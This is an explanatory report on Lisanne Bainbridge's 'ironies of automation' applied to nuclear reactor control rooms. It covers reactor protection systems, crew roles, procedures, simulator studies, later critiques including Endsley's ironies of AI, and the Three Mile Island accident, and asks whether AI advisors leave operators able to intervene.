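# Bainbridge's ironies of automation in nuclear control rooms, and whether AI advisors leave operators able to intervene

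## How a reactor control room works

A small crew of licensed operators monitors and controls a nuclear reactor from the plant's control room, day and night. Automatic equipment already does much of the moment-to-moment work, and developers are now building AI systems that diagnose faults and suggest responses. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant leaves its operators the hardest tasks while removing the practice they need to do them. AI advisors raise the same concern, because a crew that relies on software for diagnosis may not be able to step in when the software is wrong or gives no answer. Whether it can depends largely on what the crew is there to do, which follows from how a reactor behaves just after it shuts down.

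### Heat after shutdown

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, pumps drive water through the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water then runs through tubes in the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and that steam drives the turbine. According to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each main pump moves about 100,000 gallons a minute (about six cubic metres a second), and roughly a hundred other systems support the two main circuits. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, controls the pressure. Electric heaters raise it by boiling water, and a cold spray lowers it by condensing steam. If the spray cannot lower the pressure fast enough, relief valves open.

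A reactor trip is the rapid automatic or manual shutdown of the nuclear chain reaction. Control rods drop into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the reaction within seconds. The fragments of split atoms continue to decay, however, and the heat they release can melt the fuel if it is not cooled. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992) puts this decay heat at about 7 per cent of the earlier power just after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70 megawatts. It may fall to 2 per cent within an hour, but it then takes most of a day to halve, and it remains significant for weeks or months.

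After a trip, auxiliary pumps feed water to the steam generators, where it boils, and the steam carries the heat to the condenser or, if that is out of service, to the atmosphere. Once the plant has cooled and its pressure has dropped, a separate heat removal system takes over. A broken pipe makes heat removal harder because the water that should carry the heat is escaping. Emergency pumps then inject water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, from a large storage tank. When the tank runs empty after a big break, as the NRC describes, the pumps have to recirculate the water that has collected on the floor of the containment building.

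### Protection that acts before the crew can

Some protective actions have to happen faster than people can read their instruments and agree on what they mean. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes one of them, a trip on high pressure. Four separate instruments measure the pressure in the pressuriser. Each feeds an electronic switch that cuts its output when the reading reaches a fixed limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). When any two of the four switches have done this, the trip breakers lose the current that holds them closed, the rod drives lose power, and the rods fall under their own weight. One faulty instrument can therefore neither cause this trip nor prevent it. Designers also keep the protection system separate from the equipment that controls the plant in normal running, so that a fault in the controls does not disable the protection against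 it.

A leak or a broken steam pipe sets off a longer sequence called safety injection. Another chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* lists the triggers, including pressuriser pressure below 1,807 pounds per square inch on two of three channels. A single signal trips the reactor if it is still running, starts the injection pumps and auxiliary feedwater, and shuts off the main feedwater supply. It also starts the diesel generators, closes most of the pipes that pass through the containment wall, and puts the control room on filtered air. The crew cannot interrupt any of this for the first 45 to 60 seconds, because a timer disables the reset button to prevent anyone from stopping a genuine injection or leaving valves half aligned.

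After that, the crew takes over. Pressing reset removes the start signal without turning anything off. The operators can then stop pumps and move valves as their emergency procedures require. But the reset also blocks further automatic safety injection until someone starts it by hand or recloses the trip breakers. If the leak gets worse in the meantime, an operator has to notice and start the injection by hand.

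Designers use the time available in an accident to decide which actions can wait for a person. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) gave tests for whether an action could be left to operators or had to be automatic. Its current successor, the society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions need.

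Older plants left some demanding jobs to operators. At some of these plants, operators had to switch the injection pumps from the storage tank to the containment floor before the tank ran dry, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. In 1982, NRC staff estimated the benefits of further automation. The NRC's *Item B-17* records their assumptions. They assumed that operators took 10 per cent of emergency actions in the short term and half in the long term. They also assumed that automatic safety controls failed about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators failed about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These were working guesses, and the staff called the uncertainties very large. If they are right, the crew's share of the work grows as an accident goes on, and the later period is also when an AI advisor would have time to help.

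### The crew

US rules require at least two senior operators and two operators on site for a single operating reactor, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements*. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a senior operator as someone licensed both to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators. One senior operator must be in the control room and one operator at the controls at all times. In a typical crew, one operator handles the reactor side and another handles the steam and turbine side, while a senior operator supervises. Unlicensed field operators work valves and check equipment elsewhere in the plant.

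The NRC applies the rule about staying at the controls even to absences of a few seconds. In April 1994, all the licensed operators at the H. B. Robinson plant left the controls area for five to ten seconds while the reactor was at full power, and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists this as a violation. The shift technical advisor, who held no operator's licence, noticed their absence. The advisor's job is to provide engineering knowledge and accident assessment to the shift.

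The larger crew and the concern for engineering help on shift came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before then, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the rules required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. A 1985 policy lets a plant choose between a dedicated technical advisor and a senior operator who doubles as one. The choice matters when a diagnosis goes wrong, because a dedicated advisor can assess the plant without also commanding the response. French plants have a safety engineer in a similar role. These advisors and engineers are the nearest human counterpart to an AI advisor, since they assess and recommend while others work the controls.

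Most shifts are quiet. A start-up involves a good deal of manual work, but in NRC training material its main steps end with the operators placing steam generator level control in automatic. Automatic controllers then hold the main levels and pressures while the crew watches trends, keeps logs, adjusts power, releases equipment for maintenance and tests standby systems. Tests need their own attention because they can make a reactor trip more likely. An older edition of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* explains that when technicians put one of four protection channels into its tripped state, any one of the other three can trip the reactor.

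### From alarm to procedure

The crew usually learns of a problem from an alarm, which appears as a lit tile or a line on a screen and makes a sound. An operator acknowledges it, checks the related instruments and opens the alarm's response sheet, which lists likely causes and first actions. If the plant keeps drifting from its normal state, the supervisor moves to a procedure for abnormal conditions. A reactor trip or a safety injection takes the crew into the emergency procedures. They know the first few steps by heart. They confirm that the rods are in, the turbine has stopped and the emergency equipment has electricity, and they check whether safety injection has started or should have. The supervisor then reads the procedure aloud, and the operators carry out each step and report back.

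The crew then has to diagnose the fault, which can be hard. Low pressuriser pressure may mean that reactor coolant is escaping through a break or that a steam pipe has burst. A burst steam pipe lowers the pressure because the escaping steam cools the reactor's water, which shrinks. The NRC lists both accidents under the same trigger. The automatic response covers both without a diagnosis because it works on thresholds, but for recovery the crew has to know whether to replace lost coolant or isolate a steam generator.

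With event-based procedures, the crew first decides which accident it is facing, then opens the procedure written for that accident. This works well when the crew identifies the accident correctly, but if it is wrong, it will follow steps meant for another plant condition. There may also be no procedure that matches two faults occurring at once.

Symptom-based procedures start from measured conditions. The crew checks, in a fixed order of importance, whether the chain reaction is still shut down, whether the core is covered and cooled, whether the steam generators have enough water to take the heat away, and other such conditions. If a check fails, the crew follows the steps for restoring that function, whatever caused the loss. The industry adopted these procedures after Three Mile Island. When the NRC decided in 2000 that it needed no new rule on which operator actions to automate, it cited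 them among its reasons, along with better training and plant-specific simulators.

Many plants combine event-specific recovery with continued checks of the safety functions. In Westinghouse-style procedures, diagnostic steps lead to recovery actions for a specific event, while someone, often the technical advisor, keeps checking the safety functions. This check gives some protection against a mistaken diagnosis by a person or software, provided that whoever does it reads the instruments instead of relying on the diagnosis.

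### Layers of automation

Engineers added a plant's automation in layers, at different times and for different purposes. The examples of the older layers below come from NRC descriptions of Westinghouse plants.

| Layer | What it does | Example | Arrived with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action while conditions are wrong for it | Above 10 per cent power, operators cannot switch on the sensitive start-up neutron detectors, which the high neutron flux could damage | Analogue control rooms |
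| Controller | Holds a quantity near a chosen value | Heaters and spray keep the pressuriser at its set pressure | Analogue |
| Limitation | Takes a mild step to avoid a trip | One power channel above 103 per cent blocks further withdrawal of the control rods | Analogue |
| Protection | Shuts the reactor down at a fixed limit | Two of four power channels above 109 per cent cause a trip | Analogue |
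| Automatic sequence | Carries out many actions in order from one signal | Safety injection | Analogue |
| Computerised procedure | Shows a procedure on screen, and may track steps, check plant data or carry out steps | A screen that marks the current step and shows the valve's position beside it | Digital control rooms |
| Advisory system | Diagnoses conditions or recommends actions, without operating equipment | Software that names a leaking valve and proposes closing another | Digital, for the most part |

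An analogue control room, with its dials, switches and wall of alarm tiles, was therefore already automated. The NRC notes that one relay-based protection system for a large Westinghouse plant contained about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts, and that later versions used solid-state circuits to do the same job in fewer than half as many cabinets. Many plants are now hybrids, with digital screens and controllers among the original panels. Blackett (2023), in *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research Studies*, reports that specialists at a laboratory in Halden, Norway, regarded modern conventional plants as already "highly automated".

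The older layers of automation, such as controllers and trip circuits, replace manual switching, while the digital layers, such as computerised procedures and advisory systems, replace some of the looking, remembering and reasoning that the crew used to do between the alarm and the action. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) describe both kinds of digital system under development at Idaho National Laboratory. The procedure software keeps the user's place, does calculations, checks that the user has the right component and offers only the steps that fit the situation. The operator support system assesses the plant and makes recommendations, but leaves every action to the crew. An AI advisor is an advisory system that uses machine learning or a language model. Skraaning and colleagues consider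 it an open question how much operators need to know about how such software works.

Researchers describe these differences as a degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information through recommending to acting. An advisor falls in the middle of that scale because it recommends actions but leaves the operator to carry them out. How well the operator can use the controls depends on situation awareness, which is how well they perceive the state of the plant, understand it and foresee what it will do next. In a leak, that means seeing the pressure fall, recognising that coolant is escaping, and expecting the storage tank to run down. An operator who has lost track of the plant because automation has been running it is said to be out of the loop. Fatigue or a confusing display can also reduce situation awareness, so poor awareness in an experiment does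 not by itself prove that automation was the cause.

### Full-scope simulators

Serious accidents are rare, and researchers can't cause one in a working plant to study the crew's response. Most evidence about operators therefore comes from full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room closely enough to train and test licensed crews. A computer model calculates how the plant would react to each action. US federal regulations require a "plant-referenced" simulator to let crews use the real plant's procedures. Researchers can give several crews the same fault at the same point in a scenario, change one feature of the display or the automation, and compare the results.

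The Halden laboratory has worked this way since 1983. It now has three full-scope simulators and a gallery from which researchers run the scenarios and watch. Blackett also describes the laboratory's 2019 trial of a simpler teaching simulator of a small reactor, in which two former operators took part and three copies ran side by side. The simulator had 16 alarm tiles, no alarm sound and no model of the electrical systems. The researchers judged the control room layout good enough for experiments, but concluded that the alarm system would need extensive redesign because it could not present alarms from several reactors at once.

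Few licensed crews are available for experiments, which limits what the experiments can establish. The Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the laboratory's research programme, *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, reports that one crew took part in studies there in 2022 and seven in 2023, with data from three more crews at plants' own training simulators. Samples this small can reveal a large effect but easily miss a modest one. Crews also enter a simulator knowing that something is about to break, which they would not expect on an ordinary night shift. Simulators are therefore better for studying how people handle a fault than how soon they would notice one after months of uneventful running.

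## Bainbridge's argument and the claims it makes

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper in *Automatica*, a journal for control engineers. It is mainly about process industries, such as chemicals and power generation, but also uses examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony of automation, Bainbridge meant a result of automating that is the opposite of what people expected. Engineers automate a plant partly to depend less on its operators, but she argued that a more advanced control system may depend on them more.

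That general statement covers about a dozen separate claims. Some are based on experiments, some on observation of plants, and a few are openly speculative. To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out in time. The claims concern different steps, so Bainbridge could be right about one and wrong about another.

### The tasks that remain

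Bainbridge wrote that designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She gave no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that are hard to interpret. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a person, and the operator may get little help with them.

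At some older reactors, operators switch the injection pumps by hand to draw water from the containment floor. This may be one of the tasks that Bainbridge says are left to operators because designers cannot work out how to automate them. But NRC staff were able to estimate the benefits of automating such work, so it may have stayed manual because of cost.

Operators of an automated plant have two tasks left. They check that the automatic equipment is working properly, and they take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

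### Taking over by hand

Bainbridge began with manual skill. Studies had compared how experienced and inexperienced process operators move a process to a new level. Experienced operators make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the target, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings above and below it. This skill declines without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring automatic equipment may therefore control the process like a beginner.

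That operator has to wait and see what each adjustment does. If a reading then looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Correcting mistakes adds to the work. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but the operator has neither.

Strauch (2017), a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares this with a cruise ship accident in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The officer on watch thought the automatic steering had developed a fault, switched it off and steered by hand. Each correction made the swings larger, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. The swings match Bainbridge's description, but the case is weaker evidence that skill decays, because two senior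 officers had entered unsuitable settings before leaving the bridge and the officer on watch did not know about them. Investigators blamed those settings and poor training in how to use the navigation system.

Reactor operators do less of this fine adjustment than a helmsman does. In an emergency, much of their work is starting pumps and opening or closing valves, so losing manual skill probably matters less for them than losing their understanding of the plant.

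### Knowing the plant

To deal with an unusual fault, an operator must understand the plant's behavior well enough to invent a response. Bainbridge gave two reasons why people who only monitor automated equipment lose this knowledge or never acquire it. First, people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Her example was a school subject that the reader had once passed an examination in. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge only by trying things and finding out whether they work. They understand and remember little of the theory taught in a classroom without practical exercises.

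She then reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, an automated plant's early record would be a poor guide to its later one, because the first crews know things that operators no longer learn at the plant.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge had studied how process operators think, and she held that they keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already worked out, including what they plan to do next, rather than raw readings. This takes time to build up, and she noted that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automatic equipment in a hurry has not had that time and must act on very little information.

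The quarter to half an hour is how early Bainbridge observed operators arriving for work. She did not measure how long they take to form a picture of the plant, and they may spend some of that time talking to the outgoing shift. The more general point is that operators build the picture by thinking about the plant, so a good summary on a screen may not replace it.

Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor is out of practice too. Strauch's example is an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once. The operators took them for a column separation, a gap that forms in the oil as the pipe rises and falls with the land. They raised the pressure and ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed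 with them. The control centre learned of the break only after more than 17 hours, when an employee at the site called. By then the pipe had spilled over 800,000 gallons (about three million litres). The case shows that a second opinion adds little when it comes from someone with the same gaps in knowledge, though it can't show that these people's knowledge had faded, because nobody had tested it in earlier years.

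### Watching and checking

Bainbridge drew on the psychologist N. H. Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, so an audible alarm has to do it. But someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and people do not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

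Even a quiet shift in a reactor control room is more varied than Mackworth's task, so the half-hour limit may not apply to it directly.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. A controller counteracts any change in the quantity it controls, so the reading stays near normal until the controller reaches its limit. In a reactor, for instance, heaters would respond to a slow fall in pressuriser pressure by increasing their output. The pressure reading would hardly move, and the fault would show in the heater output instead. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes of this kind and to fail obviously.

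Another accident in Strauch's review fits her description closely. A Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet on its way to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The aircraft came within seconds of hitting the sea before the pilots regained control and landed. Investigators faulted the captain for not watching the instruments, which alone showed how much the autopilot was compensating.

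Bainbridge's most abstract claim is that operators who must check a computer's decisions have an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more into account and applies its criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer that judgement when the two disagree.

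Bainbridge had in mind a computer that makes decisions too quickly for people to follow. If an AI advisor names one leaking valve, the crew can check that suggestion against the instruments, which may be much easier than finding the cause unaided. But checking becomes difficult again if the advisor combined hundreds of readings to reach its answer and the crew has time to look at only five.

### Training for the unexpected

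Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. If managers found the idea laughable, they would have to provide simulators. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves in general, but only an accurate one can teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has anticipated. She therefore wanted training to cover general strategies and to let operators practise solving problems using what is already known about the plant.

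Written procedures also cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge pointed out that companies train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to supply intelligence. Symptom-based procedures ease this problem, but someone still has to recognise when a step does not suit the plant's condition.

Perhaps the final irony, Bainbridge wrote, is that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training. Operators get plenty of practice on the job in a plant with frequent alarms, but almost none in a very reliable one, where training has to provide it instead.

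Bainbridge also discussed morale. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Operators who know they can take over have some reason for confidence. Those without the skill to take over, she wrote, have a job that is both very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities it requires.

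### Following advice

Most of Bainbridge's paper is about automation that runs the plant. Near the end she discusses computers that help people make decisions, and her short section on advice applies most directly to an AI advisor.

Bainbridge first rejected having the computer give the operator instructions to carry out, because a machine could do that more reliably and the operator would be unnecessary. Advice, however, gives the operator a decision to make. She listed four kinds: what is causing a problem, which problems matter most, what actions are available, and how to carry them out. An AI advisor could offer all four.

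Bainbridge wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly than those who can work out the sequence of actions themselves, that their actions are less integrated, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She cited no study for these claims, but the rest of her paper suggests the reasoning. Operators who have worked out a plan expect certain results from each step and have the next step ready. Someone working from a list has to read each item, understand it and find the right control, and may not know how the plant should respond.

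Bainbridge's claim assumes that the operator could have found the answer alone. If a fault is so unfamiliar that operators have no idea what to do, they may still find the answer sooner with slow advice than without any. Her claim is therefore strongest for faults that operators know well, where they least need an advisor.

A delay would show up the first time a crew used an advisor, but the loss of practice might take months or years to noticeably weaken the crew's ability to diagnose faults. An experiment lasting one afternoon could measure the delay and miss this decline. Accurate advice would make the decline worse, because the more often the advisor is right, the less often the crew has to think the problem through.

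Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if a different method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement starts. This condition is very hard to meet with software built on neural networks.

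Some of the research she reported was more encouraging. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had a single quantity to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Bainbridge inferred that aids are most useful when the workload is high. In another study, pilots reported planning more deeply under autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because they did not also have to fly it. But unlike an autopilot, which takes work away, an advisory system leaves every action to the crew and gives them more to read. Sinaiko had also observed earlier that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If operators treat an advisor the same way, they will ignore it under heavy loads, when it could help them most.

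Bainbridge had a similar worry about very clear displays. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. An operator who takes in the state of the plant at a glance may therefore learn little about how it works. Bainbridge presented this as speculation, and she accepted that a display well matched to the task always helps people react quickly. An AI advisor with very clear explanations could also help operators react quickly while leaving them with little knowledge of how the plant works.

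### What would count against each claim

The table lists each claim, the part of an intervention that would be at risk if the claim were true, and a result that would count against the claim.

| Claim | What it threatens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators get the tasks designers could not automate | All four parts | Designers chose the remaining tasks to suit people, and crews do them well |
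| Unused manual skill decays | Acting in time | Operators who have not used a control for months are as smooth as those who use it daily |
| Diagnostic knowledge fades, and later generations never gain it | Diagnosing, choosing | Operators who have only known the automated plant diagnose new faults as well as former manual operators |
| A picture of the plant takes a quarter to half an hour to build | Diagnosing, acting in time | People who join in the middle of an event can explain and predict it within a few minutes |
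| People cannot watch a quiet display for much more than half an hour | Noticing | Crews spot a silent drift as quickly in the fourth hour as in the first |
| Nobody can check a better decision-maker in real time | Noticing errors, choosing | Operators accept right outputs and reject wrong ones in the time they have |
| Automatic control hides a developing fault | Noticing | Crews find a slow leak as early under automatic control as under manual control |
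| Operators learn to follow instructions but must supply intelligence | Choosing | Crews trained only on procedures cope with faults that no procedure covers |
| The most reliable systems may need the most training | All four parts | Crews at quiet plants stay as capable as others on the same training |
| Advice slows people down and deprives them of practice | Choosing and acting at once, diagnosing later | Advised crews act as fast as others, and diagnose as well when the advice stops |
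| Operators may learn little from very clear displays | Diagnosing | People trained on the clearest display do as well as others after it fails |

Bainbridge worded several of these claims as what may happen, so a single contrary result would not refute them. The claim about checking is partly a matter of logic, because if an operator had the time and knowledge to repeat every one of the computer's decisions, there would be little need for the computer. The claim can still be wrong about a particular advisor, depending on how fast the advisor works and how easily the crew can test its answers.

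### Where she would automate anyway

Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown for processes that can be shut down simply and cheaply. Her difficult cases were processes that someone has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. A reactor combines both, because it trips automatically but the crew still has to deal with the decay heat.

Failures that develop within a few seconds, as in her example of a pressurised water reactor, also call for an automatic response, whatever it costs. Keeping operators closely involved with the plant would not better prepare them for a failure that comes without warning. She wrote that the plant should not be built if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Automatic trips and safety injection are responses of this kind, and none of her ironies is an argument against them.

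For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought. The opening steps of a reactor's emergency procedures, which crews know by heart, are an example. Bainbridge argued that this requires frequent practice on an accurate simulator, and that the people who plan the training must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure they have covered every category. If a person can't complete all the actions in time, the equipment should do some of them. Manual shutdown is acceptable where the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

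Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument is therefore weaker for plants that give operators hours to think. Some newer reactors are designed to do this, or to need no early action from operators.

### How much she knew about reactors

The paper's only nuclear case is the pressurised water reactor example. Bainbridge reported no study of a reactor crew and did not mention the Three Mile Island accident, which had happened four years earlier. Her evidence came from process operators in general, laboratory studies of attention and memory, and flight simulators.

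Bainbridge's 1983 paper does not cite two nuclear studies that already existed, a 1980 evaluation of the control room and the operators' performance at Three Mile Island and a 1982 report on operators' decisions during a burst steam generator tube at the Ginna plant. Both appear in *References*, a bibliography covering her work as a whole. Her later work came closer to the subject of this report. She contributed a chapter to a book on human reliability in nuclear power in 1988, and in 1990 gave a paper titled *Will expert systems solve the operator's problems?* Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers take from human specialists, were the AI advisors of that time.

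Her claims are therefore predictions about reactors drawn from other kinds of work. Some rest on facts about memory and attention that should hold in any control room. Others depend on how often the crew acts, how much it trains and how fast the plant changes. A nuclear plant differs from the factories she knew in these respects.

### Later readings

Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by November 2016. He thought its issues remained unresolved, and he added other ironies, including that automation can conceal an operator's weak skills. The captain of an aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control speed, and while the captain concentrated on the flight path in cloud and snow, the aircraft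 slowed until it stalled.

Strauch also found that an industry can study an error thoroughly and still repeat it. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed on approach, failed to check the speed, and crashed or ran off the runway. He partly blamed designers who add more functions than training can cover, so that people qualify to operate systems they do not fully understand. Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice was still not universal, and the airline in the 2013 crash discouraged even occasional manual flying.

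All of this evidence comes from accidents, so it leaves out the occasions when a crew took over successfully or automation prevented a mistake. Strauch reported that accidents had become less frequent in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power, and he credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. That trend is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, because automation could make people worse at intervening but reduce the need to intervene enough that the total number of accidents still falls. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, concluded that the more people depend on technology and push it to its limits, the more they need skilled and practised operators as a last line of defence.

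Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make a more fundamental criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They apply Bainbridge's idea to her own field, the study of how to fit work and equipment to people. They argue that specialists in that field treat variation in what people do as a fault and try to remove it with training, procedures, design and automation. But work as people do it always differs from work as planners imagine it, and operators make up the difference by varying what they do. Trying to eliminate the variation leaves the system less able to cope, and in situations nobody planned for, breaking a rule can be safer than following it.

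This extends Bainbridge's remark about training people to obey and then expecting them to think. In Hollnagel and Dekker's version, designers imagine a worker who complies most of the time and becomes creative when necessary, though the design makes hardly any formal provision for that creativity. They also say that she did not explicitly address the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. She came close when she criticised giving people and machines the tasks each does best, arguing that this ignores how the two work together. The essay's weakness for a control room is that it offers no way to tell in advance which departures from a plan will help. The pipeline operators also used their judgement, and it led them to keep the wrong diagnosis for 17 hours.

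Another objection is that standard models of automation assume one person and one machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) raises it in a special issue of *Ergonomics* marking the fortieth anniversary of Bainbridge's paper. Field studies of hospitals, emergency services and the military show people monitoring each other's work and stepping into each other's roles. The article therefore proposes that people and AI should solve problems together, instead of leaving people to monitor a machine and intervene when it fails. In a reactor crew, the technical advisor's separate check already works somewhat like this, but it becomes less useful if everyone looks at the same AI diagnosis first.

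Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. She holds that all of Bainbridge's problems remain, because they come from the change in people's role, not from how engineers build the automation. She restates the central problem as a conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need and be able to take over. This is close to the lumberjack model, the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

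She then adds five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, relied on the chatbots and image recognition of early 2023 and has dated badly. The other four do not depend on it, and most of them get worse as AI improves:

- People find it harder to understand a system that learns, because it has no visible rules and its behaviour may change. An advisor that stays fixed between approved updates would avoid part of this.
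- People become worse at compensating for the system's weaknesses. They are poor judges of their own situation awareness, so they may not realise when they need to look more closely. In one survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent thought the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported that they had become more complacent.
- People cannot easily tell where the system's limits and biases lie, and its developers may not know either. They may therefore use it in conditions its training did not cover.
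- Fluent language hides the clues people use to judge information, such as where it came from, how old it is and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

Endsley's most important addition for AI advisors is that people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information that bears on it, which makes them more likely to confirm a wrong answer. Bainbridge worried that people who follow advice would be slow and out of practice, but Endsley's point applies even to a fresh, well-trained operator with plenty of time, because the advice has already influenced which instruments the operator looks at.

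Endsley's evidence comes mostly from aviation and driving. Her remedies include showing people what the AI perceives and expects, and testing people and AI together before anyone relies on them. She warned that long explanations are of little use to someone who has to decide quickly. She also wanted operators to practise with and without the AI, but noted that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects the skills people need to learn and keep.

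## What accident investigations found

Investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had already described the kind of situation Bainbridge wrote about. Automatic equipment started correctly, but the crew had to decide whether to leave it running, and they decided wrongly. Investigators reconstruct such decisions from recorder charts, computer logs and interviews. At Three Mile Island, and at H. B. Robinson in 2010, the operators had most of the readings they needed but misunderstood the plant's condition. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operators lost their instruments. At Browns Ferry in 1975, a fire disabled the emergency cooling, and the operators found another way to get water into the reactor.

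### Three Mile Island, 1979

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported on the Three Mile Island accident in *The Need for Change* (1979). At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically and pressure in the reactor rose. Three seconds after the pumps stopped, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, and at eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. By 13 seconds, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

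A light in the control room went out when the valve should have closed. This showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, because nothing measured the valve's position. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

At about 4:02 the falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons (3.8 cubic metres) a minute. Two and a half minutes later the operators stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

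They did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, since without a cushion of steam they would have trouble controlling the pressure. A high level there usually means that the reactor has plenty of water. But when the hole is at the top of the pressuriser, water flows up towards it, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushes more water after it. The level can then rise while the reactor is emptying. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, and the simulator the crew had trained on could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure.

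More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. This was an alarm flood, meaning that alarms arrived faster than an operator could read and act on them, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed, so the crew could not use it to work out what had happened first.

The operators had other clues. The pipe leading from the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), above the 200°F (93°C) that a procedure gave as a sign that the valve was open. The operators discounted this because they believed a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and keeping the pipe hot. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting in the containment building. At 5:14 and 5:41 the crew shut down the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating because they were pumping steam along with water. The core then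 began to uncover. At 6:22, after a supervisor arriving for the next shift took a fresh look at the readings, the crew closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak.

The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection running. It traced their mistake to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

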